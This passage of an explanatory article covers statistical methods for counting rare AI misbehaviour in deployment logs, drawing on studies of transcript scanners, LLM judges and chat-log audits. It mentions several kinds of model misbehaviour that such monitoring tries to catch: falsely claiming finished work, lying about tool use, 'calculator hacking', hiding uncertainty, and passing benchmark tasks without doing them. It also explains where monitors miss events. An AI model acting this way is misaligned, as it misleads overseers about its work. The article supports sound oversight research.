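| 0 | 69% | 802 | 610 to 990 |
| 1 | 25% | 1,345 | 260 to 2,430 |
| 2 | 5% | 1,888 | 370 to 3,400 |

The estimator is still unbiased. Most samples give a total that is too low and the rest give one that is much too high, but the average over all samples is the true total, 1,000. The variance estimator is unbiased too. But an interval is calculated from a single sample, and the estimated standard error is smallest when the estimate is too low, so the usual interval contains the true total in only about 62% of samples. Reviewers would have to read about 25,000 unflagged sessions to expect to find even five missed events.

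Resampling doesn't solve the problem when the sample contains no missed events. The bootstrap redraws records from the sample with replacement thousands of times and recalculates the estimate each time, so every resample will also contain none.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used language models to scan transcripts of AI agents taking benchmark tests. The scanners looked for flaws in the tests, such as an answer the agent could read without doing the task. During development, one scanner caught all ten confirmed cases of tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, so the bootstrap interval for its sensitivity ran from 100% to 100%. If the ten were a simple random sample of such cases, an exact interval would run from 69% to 100%.

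### Exact limits and the rule of three

An exact limit asks how many events the log could contain before the reviewers' result became implausible. If a share r of records contains the event, then n independent draws contain no events with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

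For small rates, this upper bound is very close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 1,836 clean reviews, it gives an upper bound of 0.163%, or about 1,630 missed events in the unflagged stratum, where the true number is 200.

The binomial formula treats each draw as independent, but reviewers don't read the same session twice. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this. If a stratum of N records contains D events, the chance that a sample of n has none is

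number of ways to choose n records from the N − D without events ÷ number of ways to choose n from all N

The limit is the largest D for which this chance is at least 5%. For the unflagged sessions, it is 1,624 events, compared with 1,626 from the binomial formula and 1,629 from the rule of three. The choice of formula matters only when reviewers read a large part of the stratum. If the stratum held 5,000 sessions and reviewers read 1,836 of them, the binomial limit would be eight events and the hypergeometric limit would be six.

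When reviewers find at least one event, the standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. The upper end of a 95% interval is the event rate at which reviewers would have a 2.5% chance of finding that many events or fewer, and the lower end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of finding that many or more. If reviewers find two events in a simple random sample of 2,000 sessions from a log of one million, the interval runs from about 120 to 3,600 events in the full log, whereas the usual interval runs from −385 to 2,385.

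For rare events, the usual interval is more often too narrow than too wide. With 2,000 plain random reviews of the population in the worked example, it contains the true total only about 86% of the time, mainly because it shrinks to a single point at zero whenever reviewers find no events. Hofer and colleagues describe the usual interval as conservative, meaning too wide, and use Clopper–Pearson as their baseline because the usual interval can extend below zero.

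For the two-strata design, a team can calculate an upper limit for each stratum and add them. Using 97.5% limits keeps the combined chance of error at or below 5%. With 47 events among the flagged reviews and none among the unflagged ones, the limits are about 1,000 and 2,000, which gives an upper limit of about 3,000 events in the log. This is three times the upper end of the usual interval, but it requires no assumptions about the classifier.

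### How far to rely on the score

Splitting the unflagged sessions by score, which made three strata instead of two, reduced the standard error from 343 to 167 because most of the missed events were in a borderline band of 20,000 sessions. But that design leaves only 1,167 reviews for the 977,202 sessions with the lowest scores. If reviewers find no events there, as happens in about 98% of samples, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2,500 events in those sessions. With two strata, the limit for all the unflagged sessions was 1,630.

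So the design with half the standard error has the weaker guarantee. The standard error of 167 assumes that the low band holds only 20 events, while the limit of 2,500 relies only on the reviews. If the band held 500 events, reviewers would still find none in 55% of samples. In those samples, they would report a total of about 980, with an interval that ended near 1,190, when the true total was 1,480.

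People disagree about which figure to publish. Those who favor relying on the score argue that a low score is also evidence that an event is unlikely. The event rate in the worked population falls from 28.6% among flagged sessions to 0.9% in the borderline band, so they would expect the rate in the lowest band to be well below its upper limit of 0.26%. If the rate fell by the same factor again, the lowest band would hold about 280 events. Mohl and colleagues found some support for this view, since human graders rarely found violations in benchmarks where the scanners flagged few transcripts.

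A classifier can miss a whole class of events for the same reason, and those events will then all have low scores. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in the judge built into their food-ordering agent. The judge could catch problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, but it mostly missed problems that appear only when a reader compares several turns, such as a cart containing an item the customer never ordered.

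Mohl and colleagues' results also show how much a few misses can change a sensitivity estimate. One scanner caught 14 (70%) of the 20 ambiguous-answer-format violations that people confirmed in the reviewed transcripts. But the reviewers had deliberately oversampled flagged transcripts, so each of the six misses represented many unreviewed transcripts. After weighting, the estimated sensitivity was only 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%.

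A team can always safely use the score to choose what to review, because the weights correct for unequal selection. Using the score to lower the limit requires an assumption that clean reviews can't confirm. It is better to publish the estimate with the limit of 2,500 and say which assumption would justify a lower one. A team can also lower the limit by combining months. With 1,167 clean reviews in each of twelve months, the limit for the low band falls to an average of about 210 events a month, even if the rate changes from month to month.

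### What a Bayesian prior adds

A Bayesian analysis expresses the assumption about unflagged sessions as a prior, a probability distribution for the event rate before anyone reads the sample. Hofer and colleagues' version for a yes/no judge starts with a Beta(½, ½) prior for each stratum and updates it with the sample. It then draws 10,000 plausible event rates for each stratum, calculates the total for each pair of draws, and removes the lowest and highest 2.5% of the totals to get a 95% interval.

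For the sample with 47 events among the flagged reviews and none among the unflagged ones, this gives an interval of roughly 670 to 2,200. The interval contains the true total and, unlike the usual one, allows for missed events. But its upper end depends heavily on the prior, because the sample contributes no missed events:

| Prior for unflagged sessions | Average estimate of missed events | 95% upper limit |
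|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every rate equally likely | 540 | 1,630 |
| Beta(½, ½) | 270 | 1,040 |
| Equivalent to one event in 5,000 earlier reviews | 150 | 440 |

The uniform prior reproduces the rule of three. The last prior lowers the limit to 440, which is reasonable if a team has comparable evidence from earlier reviews. If the prior is only a guess, that guess affects the limit more than the 1,836 reviews do. If the log had 1,000 missed events, reviewers would still find none in about 16% of samples, and the team would then report a 95% probability that there were at most 440.

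Hofer and colleagues report good coverage for their main methods with 300 labels, but they tested common outcomes, such as whether a summary was faithful to its source. They also found that, with fewer than about 100 to 150 labels, dividing the data into five strata gave wider intervals than the difference estimator. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how the methods would perform in a stratum with less than one expected event.

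### How many clean reviews rule out a rate

Sometimes a team only wants to show that an event is rarer than some acceptable rate. If reviewers recognize a share Se of the events they read, each review turns up an event with probability r × Se, where r is the true rate. To rule out r with 95% confidence, the team needs enough reviews that finding nothing would have a probability of at most 5%:

reviews needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r × Se)

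Mohl and colleagues used this calculation to plan their audit. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, they needed 59 clean reviews from graders who never miss a violation, or 119 from graders who miss half. Applying the formula to lower rates gives:

| Rate to rule out | Sensitivity 100% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |
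| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,446 | 59,914 |

Showing that an event is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many reviews. At five minutes a session, reviewers who make no mistakes would need about 250 hours to show that the rate is below 0.1% and about 2,500 hours to show that it is below 0.01%.

The calculation assumes that a second check removes every false positive. Mohl and colleagues consider this realistic because people would verify a supposed flaw before calling a benchmark defective. If nobody checks, false positives keep the count above zero, and no number of reviews can rule out a rate below the false-positive rate.

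Mohl and colleagues call 50% a conservative assumption for their scanners' sensitivity, but on the test set, five of the eight combinations of scanner and type of flaw had an estimated sensitivity below 50%. The lowest was 17%. At that sensitivity, ruling out a rate of 5% would take 351 clean transcripts, compared with 119 at 50% sensitivity.

People miss events too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, eight of which the first had also found. The second annotator therefore caught only about half of the first's 15, so an 80% detection rate may be optimistic for a single reader.

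Measuring sensitivity is harder than ruling out a rate, because only records that contain the event provide information about sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 confirmed violations of each type. Even after oversampling flagged transcripts, they had 62 for the most common type and 10 for the rarest.

### Classifiers that flag nothing

A classifier may return no flags because the event is absent from the log or because the classifier cannot detect it. Zhang and colleagues' pass/fail gate is a clear example of the second case, because it did not use the judge's notes about suspected bugs.

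Human reviewers found nine recurring patterns of defects in an early batch of conversations. The automatic system had caught two of them, or 22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%. Pooling several batches gives roughly 18%, the source of the "one in five" in the paper's title. The gate also missed all 23 defects in the later batch of 100 conversations, so by the rule of three, its sensitivity to defects like these is at most 13%.

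The Rogan–Gladen correction fails here. With a flagged rate of zero, the formula becomes

corrected rate = (specificity − 1) ÷ J

The numerator can't be positive, so the corrected rate is zero or negative for any classifier with a positive J. For a gate that never flags anything, the numerator and J are both zero, so the formula is undefined. Rescaling doesn't help, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero.

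Zhang and colleagues conclude that a 0% rate from such a gate can't limit the true rate without human data. That is right for their gate, because the 23 missed defects provide only a maximum for its sensitivity, and the minimum could be zero. But if the team knows a minimum for a classifier's sensitivity, it can estimate an upper limit on the true rate even when the classifier flags nothing. For example, if a classifier is known to catch at least half of all events and flags none of 100 conversations, the true rate is probably below about 6%.

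A rate above zero can be just as misleading if the flags are for something other than the event being counted. In another set of 381 conversations, the same gate failed 121. The agent had returned no response in any of those 121, so none of the failures flagged a poor-quality reply. The gate passed all 144 conversations in which the agent did respond and the judge noted possible quality problems. Correcting the 32% failure rate for sensitivity and specificity would therefore not show how many replies were bad.

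Zhang and colleagues also apply the correction to a hypothetical gate that does respond to quality. If it failed 10% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%, the true defect rate would be between 29% and 56%. They present this only as an order of magnitude. They never measured the specificity, and their sensitivity is the share of recurring patterns caught, not the share of defective conversations caught.

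One way to check a classifier that has flagged nothing is to give it staged events. If it misses ten out of ten, its sensitivity to events like these is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. If it catches all ten, it may still miss real events, because staged events may be unusually easy to recognize. Mohl and colleagues planted answers in test environments and found that the agents often did the task honestly anyway, leaving little for the scanners to detect. When the researchers told agents to announce that they had the answer, the scanners flagged almost every case, but such announcements are unrealistic.

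If the classifier can't detect the event, its flags can't guide the sampling, and the team should review a plain random sample. For the food-ordering agent, a team could instead have ignored the gate and oversampled conversations with notes about suspected bugs.

### Failures once in ten million conversations

Some events are too rare to estimate from any feasible random sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once every 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. If it includes none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three per million, 30 times the true rate. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten of these failures daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also argues that, at the scale of deployment,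 events that developers never see during testing are likely to become prominent.

The limit is higher still when nobody knows what kind of event to look for. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.43 per 100,000 for a single known behaviour, if the audit identifies every case. Williams and colleagues allowed for up to ten unknown kinds of misbehaviour, which raises the limit to about 0.76. They also assumed that the audit needs at least ten cases to detect a new kind, which raises it to the published 2.86.

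Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for the rarest failures. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves a risky tool, and all the one-in-10-million failures happen in those conversations. The failure rate within that slice is then one in 10,000, and a sample of about 30,000 conversations from it has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But if half the failures happen elsewhere, sampling only that slice will miss them. They add that the method can't find failures caused by a new capability if no earlier conversation gave the model a reason to use it.

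Dorman and colleagues change how the model generates text instead of choosing among existing records. Their method, importance sampling, draws from an altered distribution in which unusual outputs are more common, then gives each output the weight

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered distribution

This weight plays the same role as one divided by the inclusion probability in a log. The method produces the altered sample by repeatedly cutting a text at some point, generating a new ending, and accepting or rejecting the result. The experiments estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories wrote text that was very hard to read.

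The method could help a developer estimate how likely a model is to fail on a given prompt. It can't count events in an existing log, because those replies are fixed. It also needs a score that the developer can calculate with little compute for every draft and that rises as the text gets closer to the event. Readability has such a score, but for a false claim that a coding task is finished, the score would come from a classifier, so the sampling would tend to miss the events that the classifier misses.

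### Clustered records

The limits above assume that reviewers draw sessions one at a time. A team may prefer to draw users and read several sessions from each, so that reviewers have fewer projects to learn about. Sessions from the same user tend to be similar, so each additional one provides less information.

The design effect measures the loss. If reviewers read m records from each group, or cluster, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by

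design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two records from the same cluster. The formula follows from adding up m correlated values. Their total variance consists of m individual variances plus m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ times one variance. Dividing by the m variances that independent records would have leaves 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For a rare event, ρ is approximately the chance that a second record from the same cluster contains the event, given that the first one does.

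Suppose reviewers read ten sessions from each of 200 users, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 2,000 sessions give about as much information as 714 independent ones, and the standard error of the total rises from 707 to about 1,180.

Correlations in real conversations can be much higher. The counts that Ren and colleagues published for their 400 two-turn conversations imply a ρ of about 0.56 between the two replies. The design effect is therefore 1.56, so the 800 turns carry about as much information as 510 independent turns. Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers, about 36 per paper. If ρ were only 0.05, those ratings would carry about as much information as 1,070 independent ones.

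Clustering also weakens the upper limit calculated from a sample with no events. Suppose the 1,836 unflagged reviews came from about 92 users with 20 sessions each, and the 200 missed events all belonged to ten users whose every session contained one. About 98% of samples would include none of those ten users, while a sample that included one of them would add nearly 11,000 events to the estimate. When a sample contains no events, the rule of three should use the 92 users instead of the 1,836 sessions, which gives an upper limit of 3.3% on the share of users with missed events. If every session from those users could contain an event, the limit would be about 32,000 unflagged sessions.

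The same applies to repeated runs of a test. Mohl and colleagues suggest that assuming independence may make their limits too cautious when a formula generated the tasks. But suppose a team reads ten runs of each of six tasks, and any flaw in a task would show up in every run of it. If all 60 transcripts are clean, they count as only six observations, and the team can rule out only flaw rates above 39%.

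If sessions are drawn individually from the whole log as a simple random sample, the standard variance formula for the log's total holds however the events are distributed among users. Clustering still matters when estimating the agent's underlying rate, because a different set of users might have produced a very different total.

### Heavy users and the cluster bootstrap

The formula for the design effect assumes clusters of similar size. Real logs often contain a few users with thousands of sessions, and the cluster bootstrap handles these better:

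1. List the users in the data, and draw the same number of users from that list with replacement.
2. Each time a user is drawn, include all of that user's records with their labels and sampling weights.
3. Recalculate the complete estimate, including any correction for classifier errors.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

Suppose one user's automated script caused 300 of the 1,000 events in the worked population, and 700 other users caused one each. To isolate the effect of clustering, assume that the team knows every label. If the sessions were independent, the estimate of the agent's underlying rate per million would have a standard error of about 32. The cluster bootstrap gives a standard error of about 300. The heavy user is absent from about 37% of the resamples and appears two or more times in another 26%, so the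 estimates fall near 700, 1,000, 1,300 and so on. A standard error describes this distribution poorly, so the team should look at a histogram of the results.

The cluster bootstrap can't account for heavy users who aren't in the data. If a sample of 200 users excludes the one with the script, every resample excludes that user too, and the standard error is far too small. The team can avoid this by using session counts, which it knows for everyone, to put the heaviest users in their own stratum and review sessions from each of them. It can then report their events separately, which here would mean 300 events from one user and 700 from everyone else, with a standard error of about 26 for the 700.

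## Whether a correction holds for other models, dates and users

Developers often calibrate a classifier once and then apply the same correction to next month's log, a new model or another group of users. Whether the correction still holds depends on what has changed.

If only the number of events changes, sensitivity and specificity carry over. When the events in the worked example doubled, the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates still gave the right total. The correction fails when the records change in a way that alters the classifier's error rates. Suppose a new model ends each session with a longer summary, and the classifier now wrongly flags 0.3% of the sessions without a false claim instead of 0.2%. The model makes the same 1,000 false claims as before, but the classifier flags 3,797 sessions. The correction with the old error rates gives (3,797 − 2,000) ÷ 0.798 = 2,252,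 so the developer would report that false claims had more than doubled. If sensitivity had instead fallen from 80% to 60% and the false-positive rate had stayed at 0.2%, the corrected total would be 749.

The two kinds of change often happen together. Suppose a developer uses the classifier to find examples for training the model to stop making false claims. Training removes 90% of the events the classifier can catch, leaving 80, and none of the 200 it misses. Sensitivity is now 29%, and the correction with the old error rates gives an estimate of 100 events when there are 280.

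### What a fresh sample costs

Reviewing a random sample from the new log measures the classifier's errors on that log, so there is no need to assume that a correction from another log still holds. With 2,000 reviews in two strata, the estimate is unbiased however much the model or its users have changed.

Reviewing 2,000 sessions from each log takes about 167 hours at five minutes a session, or 2,000 hours a year for a monthly figure. Comparisons between logs would still be imprecise. If events doubled from 1,000 in one log to 2,000 in another, the standard error of the difference would be about 594. The increase would be only 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant by the usual test.

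Reviewing 100 random flags takes less work and would usually reveal the extra false flags caused by the longer summaries. But it can't detect a loss of sensitivity, because when sensitivity falls to 60%, the log has the same 600 correct flags that the old error rates predict. Detecting the missed events requires reviewing unflagged sessions or collecting a new set of known events.

### Sharing one calibration set between models

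Fiedler studied what happens when a team measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and uses those rates to correct another model's scores. This appeals to teams because it requires less human labelling. Comparing two models with separate calibration sets takes twice as many human labels, and each new model adds another set.

With unlimited data, the error in the second model's corrected rate is

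bias = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] ÷ J

Each change is the judge's value on the second model minus its value on the model that supplied the labels, and J also comes from that model. In the example with the longer summaries, specificity fell by 0.1 percentage points, so the bias is 0.999 × 0.001 ÷ 0.798, or 1,252 events per million.

The flagged rate equals the false-positive rate plus J times the true rate. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, subtracting one flagged rate from the other leaves J times the difference in true rates. Recovering that difference still requires dividing by J, which also magnifies any part of the gap in flagged rates that came from the judge. At a J of 0.3, an error in that gap becomes 3.3 times as large.

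Changing the estimator doesn't help. Fiedler proves that PPI++ becomes Rogan–Gladen if its human labels come from another model's data, because the weight on the flags must then be 1 ÷ J for the estimate to be unbiased. When the human labels come from the model under study, the best weight shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on those labels.

His simulations compared two imaginary models whose accuracy differed by five percentage points. In one set, the judge's J was 0.05 higher for the second model, and he lowered J for both. The 95% intervals from the shared calibration covered the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and even less often as J fell. In the other set, J stayed at 0.3 for the first model and rose from 0.3 to 0.6 for the second. By the time it reached 0.6, the shared correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than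 the judge's uncorrected scores. PPI++ with each model's own labels stayed close to 95% coverage throughout.

### A confident answer with the wrong sign

The most damaging case uses real answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The reference labels came from the answer key. Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions for calibration. For the shared version he used only Qwen's labels, as a team might if it had already calibrated its judge on the model it was replacing.

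On the 717 biology questions, Gemma was better by 4.8 percentage points on the test portion. The estimates of that difference, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
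| PPI++, each model's own labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The shared correction about doubled the error in an estimate that was already wrong, with an interval far from zero. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With the measured error rates, the bias formula predicts an estimate of Gemma's accuracy that is about 46 points too low. The actual estimate was 24.4%, about 52 points below the true accuracy of 76.6%.

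PPI++ estimated the direction of the difference correctly but not its size. The row above uses the same total number of labels as the shared correction. With twice as many labels, the PPI++ intervals were narrower and lay entirely above the true difference for both judges. The split was random and the labels came from the answer key, so the calibration questions may have favoured Gemma by chance.

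Uncorrected scores can also get the difference between two models right by accident. On the law questions, Mistral Large's scores overstated each model's accuracy by about 39 points. The two errors happened to cancel, so the scores put Gemma ahead by 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6.

### What the diagnostics can detect

Before trusting a correction shared between two models, Fiedler recommends checking J for each model to see whether the corrected estimates will be stable. Fiedler also recommends checking ΔJ, the difference between the two values, with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a calibration set.

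On the biology questions, the problem was easy to see from J and ΔJ. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ was far from zero. The problem was harder to detect on the maths questions, where J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and the intervals for ΔJ included zero with both judges. Yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero. Gemma was actually ahead by 0.3 points. Fiedler therefore treats J and ΔJ as warning signs and not as a test that a comparison can pass.

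They also use up much of the saving in labels, because measuring ΔJ takes labels from both models. A team saves labels only in later rounds, after it has established that a judge treats a particular set of models alike. Neither number shows whether the calibration answers resemble the answers the team is now scoring.

For rare events, ΔJ is a poor guide to the error in the corrected total, even when it is measured perfectly. When the longer summaries raised the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.3%, J fell only from 0.798 to 0.797, but the corrected total rose from 1,000 to 2,252. This is because a change in specificity counts 999 times as much in the bias formula as an equal change in sensitivity, whereas J weights them equally. A developer counting rare events should compare the specificities directly, although this also requires many labels. With 2,000 labelled non-events from each model,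 the standard error of the difference is about 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.1-point increase in this example.

### One correction for two groups

A fresh random sample doesn't correct a comparison between two groups if the analyst pools the reviews. Mozer considers a researcher who reviews records from both groups, calculates one average error from all of them, and subtracts it from each group's rate. Because the researcher subtracts the same number from both rates, the difference between them doesn't change.

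Write δ for a group's mean error, its true rate minus its flagged rate. The bias in the estimated difference, second group minus first, is

δ of the first group − δ of the second group

The bias from pooling doesn't depend on the number of reviews. Suppose the first model's log is the population from the worked example, with 1,000 events and 2,798 flags, and the second model's is the log with the longer summaries, with 1,000 events and 3,797 flags. If half the reviews come from each log, the pooled correction subtracts about 2,298 flags from each on average, which leaves about 500 events for the first model and 1,500 for the second. The combined total of 2,000 is correct, but the second model appears to have three times as many events as the first when they have the same number. Reviewing ten times as many sessions would only make the team more confident in this false difference.

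If review rates are equal, using the human label where there is one and the flag everywhere else reduces the bias only by the share of records reviewed. With 2,000 reviews per million sessions, the false difference would shrink from 999 events to 997.

Survey statisticians routinely address this by applying a separate correction to each group, which requires enough reviews in each. With 1,000 reviews in each of these two logs, sampled in two strata, the standard error of the difference would be about 690 events.

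Mozer's example is a writing course that makes students' essays more structured, which may also make them easier for a language model to grade. New system prompts and new models could affect a grader similarly, since they change the text it reads. She suggests comparing the errors in each group's reviewed records, and running the procedure on an outcome that should show no effect. A clear difference in that outcome would mean that the errors differ between the groups.

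### Calibrating once for many experiments

Pinterest has the strongest practical case for reusing a correction. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run there since January 2026. It measures how often people see certain kinds of content in A/B experiments, which show different versions of the site to randomly chosen groups of users (arms). The system covers about 250 arms in 100 experiments a day. Labelling a separate sample for each arm every day would take on the order of a billion labels a year for each kind of content.

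Pinterest already labels a daily sample of the whole site with a language model, and the system reuses those labels:

1. Divide the scores from an existing content classifier into bands, such as ten bands of equal width.
2. Use the labelled sample to estimate the event rate in each band across all traffic.
3. For each arm, take the share of views in each band from the logs, multiply it by the band's event rate, and add up the results.

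This is post-stratification with event rates taken from the whole site. Regular refreshes keep the calibration set close to current traffic, so its age matters less than it would for a one-off set.

The system assumes that items with the same score are equally likely to contain the event in every arm, rather than assuming constant sensitivity and specificity as Rogan–Gladen does. The system's assumption is plausible when an experiment changes which existing items people see, because the items and their scores stay the same. It is much less plausible when a developer tests a new model, which writes new records. If the new model has a different true rate, the event rates among flagged and unflagged sessions change too. This is why last month's rates gave only about 1,228 events when the population in the worked example had 2,000.

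Xu and colleagues compared the system's estimates with those from freshly labelled samples in several experiments. In one, Pinterest filtered out items with high scores for two unnamed kinds of content. The first kind's share of views fell by 0.70 percentage points (from 3.61% to 2.91%) according to the fresh labels, and by 1.03 points according to the shared calibration. The second kind's share fell by 0.31 and 0.49 points respectively. The paper describes these effects as agreeing in sign and magnitude, but the shared calibration overstated both by roughly half. The paper also says that every estimate for an experiment arm falls inside the interval from fresh labels, but one estimate, 0.87%, is below its interval, which starts at 0.91%.

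The filter may have made the assumption false. If the site replaced the removed items with similar ones that scored just below the cutoff, the lower bands would contain more of the unwanted content than they do across the site as a whole. The calibration would not account for this and would overstate the filter's effect. Sampling error could also explain some of the gap.

A second experiment changed only an icon in a menu, so it worked as the kind of no-effect check that Mozer recommends. Neither method found a significant difference.

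The third experiment was meant to show the system's main advantage, its ability to detect small changes. With fresh labels, the content's estimated share was 3.83% in one arm and 3.67% in the other, and the difference wasn't significant. The shared calibration gave a similar average difference of 0.16 points, but the difference was so consistently negative from day to day that a sign test, which counts the days with positive and negative differences, gave p < 0.001.

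That p-value doesn't account for errors in the event rates for the bands. Every day's figure uses the same rates, so an error in them repeats every day and doesn't average out. The test is good evidence that the mix of scores changed, but the conclusion that the content itself became rarer still depends on the assumption about equal scores.

Across roughly 300 audits, the system's 95% interval contained the estimate from fresh labels 92% of the time and overlapped that estimate's own interval 96% of the time. Xu and colleagues prefer the second figure as a measure of calibration, but overlap is a lenient test. Two unbiased, independent estimates with equal standard errors would have overlapping 95% intervals more than 99% of the time, so chance would explain only about two of the roughly 12 audits in which the intervals did not overlap. Some of the audits also compared the calibration with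 site-wide figures from the same daily labelling programme, which is a weak test of whether the calibration transfers to an experiment. One language model supplies both sets of labels, so audits of this kind cannot reveal that model's mistakes.

Pinterest's calibration worked well for different countries. It may not work across topics, because an image in an art section may be more likely to be AI-generated than a home-decor image with the same score. Xu and colleagues propose testing whether the event rate in each score band differs between groups. They also propose a compromise, which sets each group's rate between the site-wide rate and the group's own. Pinterest hasn't yet automated the choice of which rate to use.

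### Traffic outside the sample

Some records never have a chance of selection, so no weighting can account for them. In the deployment study by Williams and colleagues, the ChatGPT rates leave out:

- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- traffic from OpenAI's employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments, which the team's software couldn't process
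- models other than the "Thinking" versions in the GPT-5 series

The published rate of 35.2 per 100,000 for calculator hacking describes GPT-5.4 Thinking's replies between 12 and 26 March 2026 to users who remained after filtering. Williams and colleagues say that their rates are most representative of this filtered data. Readers can't use the rate for misrepresented work to estimate how often coding agents misrepresent theirs, because the data exclude coding sessions in Codex.

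The excluded traffic could have higher or lower rates. People may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, and a model working on attached files may have more chances to claim to have done work it hasn't, but nobody outside OpenAI can check either guess.

If 20% of a log is excluded and the rate in the rest is 0.1%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.08% to 20.08% without further assumptions. Assuming that events are at most three times as common in the excluded part as in the rest lowers the upper limit to 0.14%. Where privacy settings allow it, a small random sample from the excluded part would be better than that assumption.

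Forecasts have a similar problem with dates. Williams and colleagues list new tools, world events, changes to privacy settings and seasonal habits as reasons past conversations may not resemble future ones. They drew their conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

### Public conversations as a stand-in for private logs

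Outside researchers can't sample private logs. OpenAI tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their chats be released. OpenAI had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the new replies, and compared the share flagged with the share flagged in real ChatGPT traffic.

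Two publications report different figures for the test. The paper by Williams and colleagues covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The blog post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) adds GPT-5 and the older model o3, and uses 19 categories of misbehaviour. An error of 2× means the prediction was either double or half the real rate.

| | Paper, three models | Blog post, five models |
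|---|---|---|
| Average error, all categories | 2.44× | Roughly 3× for the paper's three models |
| Misaligned behaviour, grader sees the chain of thought | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Misaligned behaviour, chain of thought hidden | 3.1× | 4.0× |

In the paper, recent private conversations gave an average error of 1.75×, so the error from public conversations was clearly larger. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

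The averages cover a wide spread. In the blog post, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For a log with 1,000 flags, that range runs from about 90 to 11,000. Predictions this imprecise can separate common kinds of misbehaviour from very rare ones, but they can't replace a count.

Errors were about 37 times as large in the categories connected with agents as in the others. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools, calculator hacking and misrepresenting work completion. The 37-fold difference is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6× for misaligned behaviour as a whole, unless a few enormous errors dominate the larger figure and the smaller one comes from a different kind of average. It is unsurprising that errors were larger for agent behaviour, though, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had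 no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Hiding the chain of thought puts the grader in the position of an outside auditor, who usually can't see a model's reasoning. The paper's increase from 2.5× to 3.1× wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.115), but the effect depends on the behaviour. In the blog post, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

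All these comparisons use flagged rates from the same graders, so they test the choice of conversations, not the accuracy of the labels. They also cover only OpenAI's models, and WildChat's conversations came from people using ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 Thinking decide for itself what counted as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with synthetic conversations, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This supports the ranking, but the other three companies' production rates weren't available, so the test doesn't show how often their models misbehave in real use.
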